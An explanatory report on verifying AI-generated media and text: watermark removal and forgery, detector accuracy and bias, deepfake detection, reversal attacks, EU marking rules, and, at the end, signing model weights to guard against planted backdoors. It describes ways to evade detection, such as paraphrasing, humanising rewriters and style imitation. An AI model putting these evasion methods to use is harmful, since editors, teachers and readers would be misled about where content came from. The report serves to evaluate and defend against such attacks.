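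The first assumption is that the attacker can tell whether a changed answer is as good as the original. The argument for this is that judging an answer is usually easier than writing one. In many cases, the attacker could even ask the watermarked model to judge.

They also assume that the attacker can make small random changes, that enough of these changes preserve quality, and that a long series of such changes could turn the original into almost any other good answer.

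The proof then uses the low false-positive rate that any useful watermark must have. After enough changes, the answer hardly depends on the original, so the detector is no more likely to flag it than a text written without the key. If the false-positive rate is one in 1,000, the final answer will escape detection about 99.9% of the time. A designer could prevent this by flagging far more unmarked texts, but that would make the detector useless.

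The assumption about small changes is the more doubtful one. It fails if a question has only one good answer, though such an answer cannot carry a watermark either. It might also fail if good answers form separate groups that small changes cannot connect. Zhang and colleagues reply that watermarking usually depends on a large, connected range of good answers. This is plausible, but a watermark strictly needs only many good answers, whether or not small changes connect them.

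Under the theorem, an attack can also succeed if it changes the meaning of the original, as long as the result is equally good. A student who wants a good grade may be happy with a completely different essay, but someone who wants to pass off a particular poem or report needs to keep its content, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that they can.

Zhang and colleagues also removed three kinds of text watermark in practice. The average z-score fell from 6.2 to 1.6 for one and from 8.2 to 1.5 for another. An AI judge slightly preferred the original texts, but the comparison covered only cases in which removal had succeeded.

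Weak watermarks, which a determined attacker can remove, are still possible. Kirchenbauer and colleagues calculated that if a 1,000-word text used only green words, with half the vocabulary green, even someone who knew the key and changed the 200 most damaging words would leave a z-score of about 6.3. Zhang and colleagues expect weak watermarks to be useful for keeping AI text out of training data, tracing exact copies, and making cheating or misinformation less convenient.

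### Removal and forgery results

Ordinary rewriting often defeats text watermarks. Tamim and Khan (2026), in *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness*, summarise a 2025 study by Liang and colleagues, who tested ten methods on three language models. The detector for SynthID-Text found 99.8% of marks in unaltered text, 49.8% after moderate paraphrasing and 23.2% after translation. After one rewrite by ChatGPT, detection fell below 30% for every method. Detection also varied between models, with the green-word test catching 85.8% of texts from one model and 33.4% from another under the same attack.

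By these figures, a missing mark can be weak evidence that a marked model didn't write a text. It divides the odds that the model wrote the text by about 500 if nobody has altered the text, but only halves them if somebody may have paraphrased it. Both estimates assume that the marked model is the only AI tool the writer could have used and that the detector has a low false-positive rate.

Forgery makes a positive result less reliable. Tamim and Khan cite research by Yi and colleagues in which attackers could remove and imitate marks, including those of SynthID-Text. A false-positive rate calculated from chance excludes deliberate forgeries. If one in 1,000 of the human-written texts in a set of disputes carried a forged mark, the likelihood ratio for the green-word test would fall from 33,000 to about 950.

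The evidence on images is less clear. In April 2026, a developer published code said to weaken the SynthID watermark in some images or add it to others. AI Directory reported that Google disputed this and said the tool could not reliably remove the watermark.

Because a watermark can survive small edits, a long watermarked text will probably still test positive after someone inserts a false sentence, whereas a signature check would fail. A positive result therefore does not show that the AI model wrote any particular sentence, and the dispute may be about a single sentence.

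### Watermarks as evidence in court

US federal judges assess scientific evidence by the *Daubert* factors, named after a 1993 Supreme Court case. They consider whether the method can be tested, whether it has been peer reviewed, its error rate, the standards for using it, and whether experts generally accept it. In July 2026, Tamim and Khan tested three text watermarks against these factors and a US government guide to digital forensics. The watermarks were the green-word method, a variant called Unigram that uses the same green list throughout a text, and an open-source version of SynthID-Text.

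| Method | Marked texts missed before any change | Unmarked texts wrongly flagged | Detected marks lost after paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green words | 21 of 30 | 0 of 237 | 100 of 100 |
| Unigram | 25 of 30 | 0 of 237 | 41 of 41 |
| SynthID-Text | 24 of 30 | 10 of 184 | 58 of 59 |

Tamim and Khan concluded that all three methods passed on testability and peer review but failed on error rates and standards. They gave partial credit for acceptance, because researchers accept the methods but forensic examiners do not yet use them.

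The miss rates were high partly because the texts were only 50 tokens long. If half the vocabulary is green, at least 40 of 50 tokens have to be green for z to exceed 4. In the trial by Kirchenbauer and colleagues, which used a different model, the same kind of test caught 98.4% of 200-token passages. The study therefore gives strong reason for caution with messages and short reviews but provides little evidence about long reports.

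All 59 paraphrases in the last column are versions of just six texts, the only ones of the 30 marked texts that the SynthID-Text detector had found. Unmarked text scores about 0.5 on average under this method, and the detector flagged anything above 0.53. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false positives but missed even more marked texts. Google's own system may behave differently from the open-source version.

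Tamim and Khan imagine a defence lawyer who paraphrases the prosecution's text and shows that the detector no longer finds a watermark. They treat this as the collapse of the evidence, but the original text still has its watermark. The lawyer would do better to ask how often the detector flags unmarked texts and whether somebody could have forged the mark.

Answering those questions may require the AI company's help. Only someone with the key can check for Claude's mark, so a defence expert would need access to Anthropic's detector to repeat the test. C2PA signatures avoid this problem because anyone can check them. Zhang and colleagues mention a 2023 proposal by Fairoze and colleagues to embed a similar signature in the text itself, which would let both sides run the test.

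## Judging text and media that carry no mark

Most of the texts and pictures that editors and teachers have to judge carry no credential, and no watermark they can test for. A detector must then rely entirely on patterns in the words, pixels or sound that distinguish machine output from human work.

### What gives a text away

One method measures how predictable a text is, since language models tend to pick words to which they assign a high probability. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) describes the simplest detector of this kind, which averages the logarithms of the words' probabilities and treats a high average as a sign of AI. The detector can mistake predictable human writing, such as a form letter, for AI text.

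Commercial detectors such as Pangram use neural networks trained on labelled examples. Pangram's developers pair human texts with closely matching AI-written ones, so the network cannot rely on differences in subject to tell them apart. They also find human texts that the network wrongly flags and train it further on those.

A third option is to ask a general-purpose AI model whether a text was written by AI. The literary magazine Granta was widely mocked in May 2026 for asking Claude this about a prize-winning story. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, found that the latest models identify AI writing about as well as specialised detectors. They gave each model a single document and asked it to list telling features, quote examples, and judge separately who had the ideas and who wrote the prose.

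A model's explanations let a reader check its reasons, which are sometimes bad. Claude Opus 5.5 occasionally argued that a text must predate language models because it mentioned an early date. When it used this argument on texts in which AI had put human ideas into words, its accuracy at identifying who wrote the prose fell from 80% to 35%. Such cases were uncommon, and changing every year to 2026 in 190 dated documents altered at most four of its verdicts.

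People with practice can also recognise AI prose. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, cite research by Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, who found that people who often use ChatGPT for writing detect AI text accurately. This finding doesn't justify trusting the hunch of someone who rarely uses such tools, and expert reading is too slow for a website or journal that receives thousands of texts.

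### From a score to a verdict

A detector usually gives each text a score and flags the text if the score reaches a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more AI text but also flags more human text. Jabarian and Imas recommend first choosing the highest acceptable false-positive rate, then adjusting each detector's threshold to meet it and comparing how much AI text each detector misses. A university that might punish a student needs a very low rate, while a website that filters product reviews could accept a higher one.

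Pangram's score is not the probability that AI wrote the text. In Jabarian and Imas's data, the threshold that best separated human from AI writing was about 0.002 for restaurant reviews and almost exactly 1 for novels.

A badly placed threshold can make a detector look much worse than it is. For *SnapJudge* (2026), Huang, Pruthi and Dhingra removed proofs from mathematics papers and had AI models write replacements. At its default setting, Pangram 4 caught 32.4% of the proofs by leading models. When the researchers moved the threshold so that Pangram flagged 0.1% of human passages, it caught 65.6%. They set that threshold using only 3,000 human passages, so it depends on about three false alarms.

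Their own detector, SnapJudge, examines a picture of the page and caught 92% of the same kind of proofs at the same false-positive rate. Extracting text from a PDF damages the layout of formulas, which contains useful clues.

Some detectors also return a "mixed" verdict, and users must decide whether to count it as "AI". *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports that GPTZero, another commercial detector, had a very low false-positive rate when only confident "AI" verdicts counted. Including "mixed" and less confident verdicts raised the rate about tenfold.

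### How often a flag is right

As with the newspaper's photographs, the chance that a flagged text is machine-written depends on how common machine-written texts are. Suppose a detector catches 95% of machine-written texts and wrongly flags 1% of human ones, a likelihood ratio of 95. The table shows the results for 10,000 texts.

| Share written by machine | Machine texts flagged | Human texts flagged | Flags that are right |
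|---|---|---|---|
| One in ten | 950 | 90 | 91% |
| One in a hundred | 95 | 99 | 49% |

A teacher whose students rarely use AI would be wrong about half the time if every flag led to an accusation.

A much lower false-positive rate largely solves this problem. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) ran Pangram on 5,000 scientific abstracts published before ChatGPT existed, and it flagged one. At that rate, 0.02%, a detector would flag about two of the human texts in the second row, and 98% of its flags would be right. One error is too few to estimate the rate precisely. At the upper end of the 95% confidence interval, 0.11%, about 90% of flags would be right.

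In 2026, NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, used Pangram to screen one track and rejected 178 of its submissions (18.4%) without review. If Pangram's false-positive rate for abstracts also applied to these papers, then even at 0.11% it would wrongly flag at most about one human-written submission, so such errors could not explain most of the rejections.

### Independent tests of text detectors

Jabarian and Imas tested four detectors on 1,992 human passages from six genres, all written before 2020, and on matching passages from each of four AI models. On news, blogs, novels and résumés, Pangram almost never mistook human text for AI text or AI text for human text. GPTZero wrongly flagged about 0.7% of human passages overall. An open-source detector built to recognise GPT-2, a model from 2019, wrongly flagged between 31% and 78% of human passages, depending on the genre.

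The researchers then ran the AI passages through StealthGPT, a program that rewrites text to seem human-written. Pangram still caught nearly all the longer passages, but GPTZero missed about half or more in most genres. A detector with a low error rate on unaltered text may therefore do poorly on text rewritten to avoid detection.

In June 2026, the research group Epoch AI tested newer detectors on passages of about 500 words. The human passages came from 99 bloggers, fiction writers and scientists. Three leading AI models wrote the rest, some from a short prompt and others from five passages by a particular author with an instruction to imitate the style.

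| | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human passages wrongly flagged, of 495 | 0 | 0 | 19 |
| AI passages missed with a short prompt, of 297 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| AI passages missed with imitation, of 297 | 30 | 32 | 53 |

All three detectors did worst on imitated scientific writing, missing between 24% and 29% of it. Pangram missed 16 of the 33 scientific imitations by Google's Gemini. Giving a model five sample passages is therefore an easy way to improve the chance of escaping detection, although the detectors still caught most imitations.

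The largest comparison, by Desai and colleagues, used 36,427 documents from 24 public collections. Gemini 4 Carbon and Pangram 4.1 each caught 97% of the fully AI-written texts. Of 9,687 human texts in English, Gemini wrongly flagged one and Pangram none. One of the researchers works for Pangram's developer, but the tests by Jabarian and Imas and by Epoch AI also found very few false positives for Pangram.

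Leading models can now sometimes identify which company's model or which person wrote a text, as well as whether it was written by a human or a machine. Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98% of texts by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, though no model got above 35% for texts by models from eight other developers. Claude Fable 5.2 correctly named the reviewer for 55% of 15,000 anonymous reviews for a 2020 machine-learning conference, without a list of candidates or access to the web. The reviews had never been public, so it must have recognised the reviewers from their other writing.

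This creates a privacy risk similar to that of signed credentials, but harder to avoid. A filmmaker can delete a manifest that contains her name, but a writer with thousands of published pages cannot easily change a recognisable style. People who had published little were much safer. Opus 5.5 did not identify the author of any of the 91 stories by writers unfamiliar to it.

### Whether better generators must win

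The best-known argument that detection will fail as AI writing improves is a theorem in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues, 2023). The theorem uses the *total variation distance*, or TV, between human and machine writing. For any group of texts, such as all those that contain a certain phrase, people and the machine may differ in how often they produce texts in that group. TV is the largest such difference across all groups. It is 0 if the two sources produce each text equally often and 1 if they never produce the same text.

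The texts a detector flags also form a group, so the share of machine texts it catches minus the share of human texts it wrongly flags cannot exceed TV. A detector can catch 95% of machine texts while wrongly flagging 1% of human texts only if TV is at least 0.94.

Sadasivan and colleagues state the limit in terms of the *area under the curve*, or AUC. This is the probability that a detector gives a random machine text a higher score than a random human text, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. For any detector,

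AUC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

If the total variation distance (TV) between human and AI text is 0.2, a detector's AUC cannot exceed 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68. Better engineering cannot raise this limit for a single text.

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied that a checker often has more than one text. Suppose 60% of a machine's posts contain some phrase, compared with 40% of a person's, and nothing else differs. The total variation distance (TV) for one post is 0.2, so a single post is weak evidence. In 100 independent posts, a machine will use the phrase in about 60 and a person in about 40. Flagging accounts that use it in more than 50 would miss about 3% of machines and wrongly flag about 2% of people.

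If the total variation distance (TV) for one sample is a small number δ, the number of samples needed for a given AUC grows roughly as 1/δ², so halving the distance requires about four times as many samples. Longer texts also help because they contain more word choices. Relying on more text works well for a social media account with a long history, less well for one essay, and badly for an account that mixes human and machine posts.

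Both results are mathematically sound, but neither establishes how large TV is for real models. Sadasivan and colleagues assumed that better models would reduce TV. Their evidence came from small networks trained on artificial sequences and from four sizes of GPT-2, with the vocabulary reduced to five groups of tokens.

Newer measurements do not fit that assumption. Nakajima and Mizuno had 23 model versions, released between June 2023 and August 2026, rewrite 4,000 abstracts, then trained a detector for each version. With 1% of human abstracts wrongly flagged, the median detector caught 99.9% of its version's rewrites, so by the rule above, TV must be about 0.99 for a typical version. Even for Muse-Glimmer, the newest of the 23, the detector caught 97.4%, so TV is at least about 0.96.

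Detectors also fail when new models write differently from old ones. When Nakajima and Mizuno trained detectors only on a company's earlier model versions, the detectors still caught more than 85% of rewrites by 18 of 20 new versions. But they caught only 26.6% for GPT-5 and 3.8% for Muse-Glimmer, the two versions whose vocabulary had changed most from their predecessors'.

Detectors trained on newer models can also fail on older ones. Those trained on OpenAI's three latest versions caught at most 0.2% of rewrites by GPT-4, a much older and weaker model. If detectors failed because the text was too good, GPT-4's rewrites should have been easy to catch.

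Pangram was similarly uneven, missing 6.5% of rewrites by GPT-5 but 79.8% of those by Muse-Glimmer. Its miss rate showed no significant trend by the models' release dates. Pangram's developer has since retired the version tested. The rewrites kept the content of human abstracts, which may make them harder to detect than texts that AI wrote from scratch.

Retraining is the obvious remedy, but both ways the researchers tried to cover every model at once had drawbacks. When they ran all 23 detectors and flagged any abstract that at least one detector flagged, they wrongly flagged 11.9% of human abstracts. A single detector trained on all 23 versions wrongly flagged only 0.8% but missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites.

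Progress in AI also improves detection. On a sample of 860 documents, Desai and colleagues found that accuracy at judging who wrote the prose rose from 55% for GPT-4o in 2024 to 94% for Fable 5.2. So far, then, the claim that detection must fail is wrong for ordinary AI writing. The claim is stronger when someone deliberately imitates a human style, as Epoch AI's tests show. Sadasivan and colleagues warned that adversaries could train models for that purpose.

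### Faces, voices and video

Detectors for pictures and sound look for physical and statistical traces. *A Review of Tools and Technologies to Combat Deepfakes* (Erokhin and Komendantova, 2026) describes the main kinds. A program that pastes one face onto another may leave a visible boundary or warp the skin around it. Generators can also leave unusual patterns in an image's *frequencies*, which describe how quickly brightness changes from one point to the next. A forger who knows this can adjust the frequencies without visibly changing the image.

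Video offers more to check. A real face changes colour very slightly with each heartbeat, and software can look for this pulse. But makeup, poor light or a low frame rate can hide it, and future generators may be able to fake it. Audio detectors examine how the mix of frequencies in a voice changes over time. Other detectors compare the sound with the picture, for example by checking whether the lips could have made the sounds. If the speaker is well known, an examiner can compare the facial movements and voice in the clip with those in genuine recordings.

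These detectors often do well only on the kind of material they were trained on. The review gives results from a common benchmark for 14 visual detectors, all trained on the same collection of manipulated faces. Thirteen did worse on other collections. Xception, a widely used detector, fell from an average AUC of 0.945 on familiar material to 0.772 on unfamiliar material. None of the 14 exceeded 0.79 on unfamiliar material.

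The practical effect is larger than those figures suggest. If the scores for real and fake clips follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUC of 0.945 that wrongly flags 5% of real clips catches about 73% of fakes. With an AUC of 0.772 and the same false-alarm rate, it catches about 28%. It is then less than six times as likely to flag a fake clip as a real one, and a clean result is very weak evidence that a clip is real.

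Detectors will probably do even worse on material found online, because the unfamiliar collections are also research datasets, whereas a clip on social media may come from a new generator and have been edited and compressed several times. Erokhin and Komendantova conclude that performance often drops substantially in these conditions. The 14 detectors date from 2018 to 2022, so the exact figures may not apply to current products.

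Most of this work also concerns faces, but a picture of a flooded station gives an editor no pulse or lip movements to examine. Erokhin and Komendantova consider physics-based checks promising because video generators still make mistakes about how objects move and collide. These checks are not yet ready-made forensic tools, and a still photograph has no motion to check.

### Who bears the errors

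A detector's average error rate can hide a much higher rate for some writers. In 2023, Liang and colleagues tested seven early detectors and reported a heavy bias against people writing in English as a second language. *A flag is not a verdict*, a training module on AI at work, contrasts this with a 2026 study by Van Vlasselaer and colleagues, who tested four tools on 160 long papers. The human papers all dated from before 2019 and were by graduate students who were not native English speakers. Three of the four tools flagged none of the human papers.

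This is good evidence that not every detector has the bias seen in 2023, but it is weaker evidence against rare errors. Even if all 160 papers had been human-written, a tool with a true false-positive rate of nearly 2% could have flagged none of them by chance. Results might also be worse for short essays than for long papers.

HEPI's *Catching the wrong students*, an opinion piece from a British higher-education think tank, argues that AI detection threatens international students in particular. It reports that the University of Waterloo stopped using Turnitin's AI detector in September 2025 because it was unreliable and could lead to wrongful accusations, and that Curtin University did the same in January 2026.

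Errors also vary by subject and genre. In Epoch AI's test, Originality.ai wrongly flagged about 10% of human-written fiction passages, which accounted for 16 of its 19 false alarms. In Nakajima and Mizuno's study, Pangram missed 45.2% of rewritten abstracts in the health sciences but 26.5% in the social sciences, so a journal using it would enforce its rules unevenly across fields despite its low false-positive rate.

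Even an accurate detector can treat writers unequally if it counts help with language as AI writing. Desai and colleagues classed prose as AI-written if a model had polished it at all, and in one collection the lightest polishing changed a median of 2% of the words. Pangram applies its "AI-assisted" label only above a certain amount of editing. A student who writes an essay in a second language and has a model correct it could therefore get different verdicts from two detectors that both work as intended.

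## What to conclude when credentials, watermarks and detectors disagree

A photograph of a flooded station might have a valid credential that describes it as a camera picture, a watermark from an AI image tool, and a low score from an AI detector. An editor faced with these conflicting results would be making a mistake to take a majority vote, because some of them are much stronger evidence than others.

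### An order for checking a media file

The credential comes first because a pass is clear-cut and applies to one exact file. The watermark comes next, since a good watermark test rarely gives a false alarm. Forensic examination, by a person or an AI-based detector, comes last because it is the least certain.

| Check | Result | What the editor may conclude | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credential | Trusted, unrevoked, and discloses AI | An AI tool made or altered the picture | Find out how much of the picture is AI, then stop |
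| Credential | Trusted, unrevoked, and mentions no AI | Nobody has changed the file since the signer signed it | Test for a watermark |
| Credential | Missing, broken or from an unknown signer | Very little | Test for a watermark |
| Watermark | Leads to a stored credential whose hash matches the file | The same as if that credential were attached | Read the stored credential, then stop |
| Watermark | Present, with no matching credential | An AI tool probably made or altered some of the picture | Look for the original |
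| Watermark | Present, but the attached credential mentions no AI | At least one of the two is false or incomplete | Hold the picture until the source explains it |
| Watermark | Absent | Little, and nothing about tools the decoder cannot recognise | Stop if the credential was trusted; otherwise examine the picture |
| Forensic examination | Signs of AI, or none | AI use is more likely, or less | Look for evidence outside the file |

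The editor stops when further checks of the file would reveal little more about its origin. The editor still needs another source to establish whether the station flooded. If every check finds nothing, the origin is unknown. The editor can then call the sender, ask for the original file and look for other pictures of the station taken that day.

### Microsoft's 60 combinations

Much of this order comes from a Microsoft study, *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), which worked out what software could conclude from a C2PA manifest, a watermark and a fingerprint together. The study assumed favourable conditions, in which a company generates and signs a picture in a secure cloud service and adds all three protections. The company stores a copy of the manifest, which software can find from either the watermark or the fingerprint.

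One analysis that allows for attacks and errors lists 60 possible combinations of results, of which 20 give high confidence. In 16 of those 20, the manifest attached to the file is valid and its hash matches the file. In the other four, the attached manifest is missing or doesn't match, but the watermark leads to a stored manifest whose hash matches the file. Of the other 40 combinations, 28 give low or very low confidence and 12 support no conclusion.

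Both routes to high confidence depend on an exact hash match. If someone crops the flood picture slightly, the watermark may survive and lead to the stored manifest, but the hash will no longer match. The mismatch doesn't show whether the crop removed empty sky or a sign showing that the station was somewhere else, so confidence is low. A fingerprint has the same weakness, because a small edit can change a picture's meaning without changing its fingerprint.

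The 20 combinations are not a success rate. Young and colleagues expect most files to have no usable provenance until C2PA becomes more common.

Young and colleagues suggest that tools for the public show only high-confidence results and leave weaker ones to forensic investigators. This would prevent people from reading too much into a doubtful match, but someone who checks an accurate unsigned photograph would learn nothing. Young and colleagues recognise this problem for footage of human rights abuses, which witnesses often record without any provenance tools. An editor is closer to an investigator than to an ordinary reader and should ask for the weaker results too. For example, a fingerprint match with a picture from last year's flood would be low-confidence evidence but worth following up.

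### Devices that sign offline

In this study, high confidence means that the file and the signed statements are unchanged. Whether the statements were true when they were signed depends on how secure the signing device was. Young and colleagues conclude that conventional cameras and computers working offline cannot provide high-confidence results.

A computer's owner usually has administrator rights and can replace or alter any program on it, including the one that writes manifests. Special hardware can prevent a thief from copying the secret key, but it does much less to prevent an unauthorised program from using the key where it is. The result would be a valid signature on false statements, as with the Nikon Z6 III.

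Phones are safer because Android and iOS can detect whether the owner has bypassed the system's protections and confirm that the signing program is running unmodified. For cameras, Young and colleagues recommend a *secure enclave*, a part of the hardware that the rest of the device cannot interfere with. They want such devices to be widely available because people in dangerous places often have to record without an internet connection.

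A cloud service's credential can show with high confidence that its AI made a picture, but a camera's credential for a real scene is easier to fake. Credentials may therefore be less reliable for the pictures editors most need to verify. Microsoft, which co-founded C2PA, has an interest in ranking cloud credentials above camera credentials because it also sells cloud AI services, but the argument about administrator rights holds regardless of who makes it.

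### When a detector disagrees with a credential

Young and colleagues treat AI-based detectors as a last resort. They estimate that Microsoft's own detectors could be about 95% accurate on pictures from known generators if nobody tries to fool them, but call this figure speculative. They also warn that a better detector can do more damage when it fails, because people trust it more.

A detector's result should rarely outweigh a strong credential. Suppose that one in 1,000 pictures with a trusted credential from a particular agency is fake, and that a detector is 19 times as likely to flag a fake as a genuine picture. If the detector flags one of these pictures, the chance that it is fake is still only about 2%. That may be enough reason to call the agency, but not to make an accusation.

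Detectors are most useful for pictures with no provenance information. Someone who runs an open-source image generator on their own computer can avoid adding any mark, and a forensic examination may then be the only check left.

### Real photographs made to look fake

In a *reversal attack*, someone makes authentic media appear synthetic or synthetic media appear authentic. Young and colleagues give an example that requires no forgery. An attacker uses an AI editing tool to change a trivial detail in a real photograph. The tool accurately records in a signed manifest that AI altered part of the picture, and it adds a watermark. The attacker then shares this copy, and anyone who wants to deny the event in the photograph can point to the AI label.

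A checking tool that reads only the watermark would correctly report that AI had generated or modified the picture, but many people would take this to mean that the event never happened. A better tool would show the original picture and mark the area that changed, so readers could see that the edit had nothing to do with the event. Young and colleagues recommend displaying both, and they want social media platforms to let users download the full manifest.

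People can also use a correct detector result to discredit a real photograph. They make a near-copy of it with AI, get a detector to flag the copy, and present the result as evidence that the original is fake.

The best defence is an earlier version of the picture. If the photographer signed the original at the time and kept the file, the manifest and timestamp can show that it existed before the altered copy. Young and colleagues consider a signature on the original the only trustworthy protection against claims that a real picture is fake. An unsigned original is weaker evidence, but comparing it with the altered copy can still establish what changed, as it did for the White House picture of Nekima Levy Armstrong.

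### A valid credential beside an AI watermark

An image's content credentials and its watermark can both be valid and still contradict each other. In *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026) generated 500 images with an AI model and added Pixel Seal, a watermark developed by Meta. They signed two versions of each image with different C2PA manifests. One manifest disclosed that AI had made the image, while the other described only an edit in a photo program and left out the field for AI origin. The C2PA standard allowed this omission, so both manifests were valid.

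When the researchers uploaded an image with the misleading manifest to a public C2PA checking tool, the tool presented it as edited by a person and did not mention AI. It warned only that it didn't recognise the issuer of the certificate, which the researchers had made themselves. The tool did not check for a watermark.

Nemecek and colleagues proposed checking both the manifest and the watermark, and flagging any file that has an AI watermark but a valid manifest that doesn't mention AI. They tested this rule on 3,500 files, made by processing 500 images in seven ways. It classified every file correctly, including all 2,000 with contradictory signals. The researchers had compressed, cropped or altered 1,500 of these to imitate a screenshot before signing them.

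The perfect score mainly shows that Pixel Seal survives mild changes. The test counts the watermark as present if the decoder recovers more than 75% of its 256 bits. An unmarked image matches about half of them by chance. If the bits behave like coin flips, 75% is eight standard deviations above that, so accidental matches would be extremely rare. Even in the worst case, the decoder recovered 90% of the bits from a marked image.

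The experiment did not include genuine photographs, other watermarks or deliberate attempts at removal. If an attacker removed the watermark, the misleading manifest would be the only signal left. An editor who accepts credentials only from trusted signers would have rejected the ones in this experiment. Nemecek and colleagues argue that someone could get credentials from a trusted signer by opening an AI image in a program such as Photoshop, editing it lightly and exporting it, but they did not test this.

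Their result is still a good reason to look for a watermark after a credential passes. A valid manifest cannot rule out that an AI tool made the picture before the signer signed it. Young and colleagues' procedure stops once the credential passes, and their list of 60 combinations, which they call incomplete, does not include a valid manifest alongside a watermark that leads to a different file's record.

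A contradiction between these signals does not show which one is wrong. Someone may have disguised an AI image as a photograph, a photographer may have used an AI tool to remove a speck of dust before signing the image, or an attacker may have forged a watermark on a real picture. The editor should ask for the file as it was before the last edit, because that file would be different in each case.

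### What a missing mark is worth

Most pictures have no signals, so there is nothing to conflict. How much an editor can infer from a missing mark depends on what share of AI images lack one. Suppose, for illustration, that half of AI images and all camera images have no mark the editor can detect, and that a picture is equally likely to come from AI or a camera. Among 200 such pictures, 100 from cameras and 50 from AI tools would be unmarked, so the chance that an unmarked picture came from AI would be 50 in 150, or one in three.

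In general, a missing mark multiplies the odds that an image is AI-made by the share of AI images that lack one. The table shows the result for two starting probabilities, including the earlier newspaper example, where one picture in fifty was AI-made.

| Assumed share of AI images without a detectable mark | Chance of AI origin, starting from 50% | Chance of AI origin, starting from 2% |
|---|---|---|
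| 90% | 47% | 1.8% |
| 50% | 33% | 1.0% |
| 10% | 9% | 0.2% |

The share of AI images without a watermark is unknown. Nemecek and colleagues cite a survey in which only 38% of AI image generators had adequate watermarking. If each generator produced the same number of images and every watermark survived, 62% of AI images would be unmarked, and finding no watermark would lower the chance that an image is AI-generated from 50% to 38%. In practice a few large services may produce most images, so the real share could be quite different. It also depends on the decoder, because an editor who can detect only one company's watermark has to count every other company's images as unmarked.

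A missing credential and a missing watermark together may tell an editor no more than one of them alone. Suppose that half of AI images have both marks and the other half have neither. Once the editor knows that the credential is missing, the missing watermark adds no information, and the chance of AI origin stays at one in three. Treating the two as independent would wrongly reduce it to one in five.

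Anyone planning to deceive a newspaper can choose a generator that adds no marks or try to remove them. Close to 100% of such pictures will have no mark, so when deliberate forgery is a possibility, a missing mark is even weaker evidence that a picture is genuine, and amounts to almost none.

### The EU's marking rules

The EU is trying to make unmarked AI content less common. Since August 2, 2026, Article 50 of its AI Act has required providers of AI systems to mark the images, audio, video and text their systems generate, so that software can recognise them as artificial. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) gave providers of systems already on the market before that date until December 2 to comply. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover,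 whichever is higher.

The law exempts tools that only assist with standard editing or do not substantially alter what the user supplies, and systems used to investigate crime, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss. The European Commission gives spelling and grammar correction as examples of standard editing. Separately, people and organisations that use AI systems must disclose deepfakes and some AI-written text on matters of public interest. Special rules apply to artistic and satirical works, and to text that a person has reviewed and taken editorial responsibility for.

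The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), written by independent experts and published in June, sets out the details of marking. Signing is voluntary, but the code offers companies a recognised way to show that they comply with the law. About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (European Commission, 2026).

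The experts concluded that in most cases no single technique is all of effective, reliable, hard to remove and compatible with other systems. Signatories must therefore add both signed metadata and an invisible watermark to images, audio, video and documents such as PDFs. Plain text cannot hold metadata, so a watermark is enough, and very short text doesn't need one. A single mark is also enough for certain closed devices, mainly instructional ones, that keep their output on the device. A company may use one technique for everything if it can prove it works at least as well as two.

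Signatories must also provide a detection tool, normally free of charge. The tool must show whether a result comes from metadata, a watermark or forensic detection, which would help an editor decide how much weight to give it. Users must be able to download a signed copy of the result with a hash of the file, so a newspaper could later prove what the tool's result was for a picture. Forensic detection is optional because the experts did not consider it mature enough.

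By February 2, 2027, signatories must make their watermark detectors work together. They could, for example, build a shared detector or give each file a public signpost showing which detector to use. Either would spare editors from trying one company's tool after another.

Ball (2026), in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*, points out that someone who receives a marked picture in a group chat learns nothing from a mark that only software can read. The free detectors partly solve this problem, but companies may restrict their text detectors to verified experts. Critics also say that watermarks make AI writing worse. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, reports that experts reject this claim, and Google's comparison of 20 million Gemini answers supports them.

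Young and colleagues object to laws that set requirements that can't be met. California's AI Transparency Act, for instance, requires marks that are "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", although skilled attackers can remove even the best watermarks. The Act requires this only as far as is technically feasible, and the EU's law has a similar limit, but the public may still overestimate what the marks can do.

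The Code also does not prevent reversal attacks. Signatories must record whether AI generated or manipulated a file, but the Code only encourages them to record the kind of edit and does not require their detection tools to show where it is. A real photograph with one trivial AI edit could therefore receive a compliant AI label without any indication that the edit was trivial.

Many AI images will remain unmarked. According to the law firm Cobalt, companies do not have to mark content that was in circulation before August 2. Young and colleagues expect malicious content from open-source models to carry no marks either. As more companies comply, a missing mark will become better evidence that an ordinary new picture did not come from AI, but it will be weak evidence about a picture made to deceive.

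## Verifying the signature on a model's weights

Credentials and watermarks apply to a model's outputs, but developers can also sign the model's *weights*, the numbers learned in training that determine how it behaves. A hospital that downloads a model to summarise patients' records receives billions of these numbers and needs to know that they are the ones the developer released.

The people who train a model are rarely the people who run it. Google describes three usual stages: one team trains a large general model, another trains it further for a particular task (*fine-tuning*), and a third builds it into an application. The teams may work for different companies, and they pass the model along through a *model hub*, a store such as Hugging Face or Kaggle. An attacker who gets into any of these stages could alter the weights, for example to plant a *backdoor*, behaviour that appears only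 when a particular trigger is present. Someone reading a program's source code might notice a backdoor such as a second password, but reading a model's weights won't reveal one, because they are only a list of numbers.

### How OpenSSF Model Signing works

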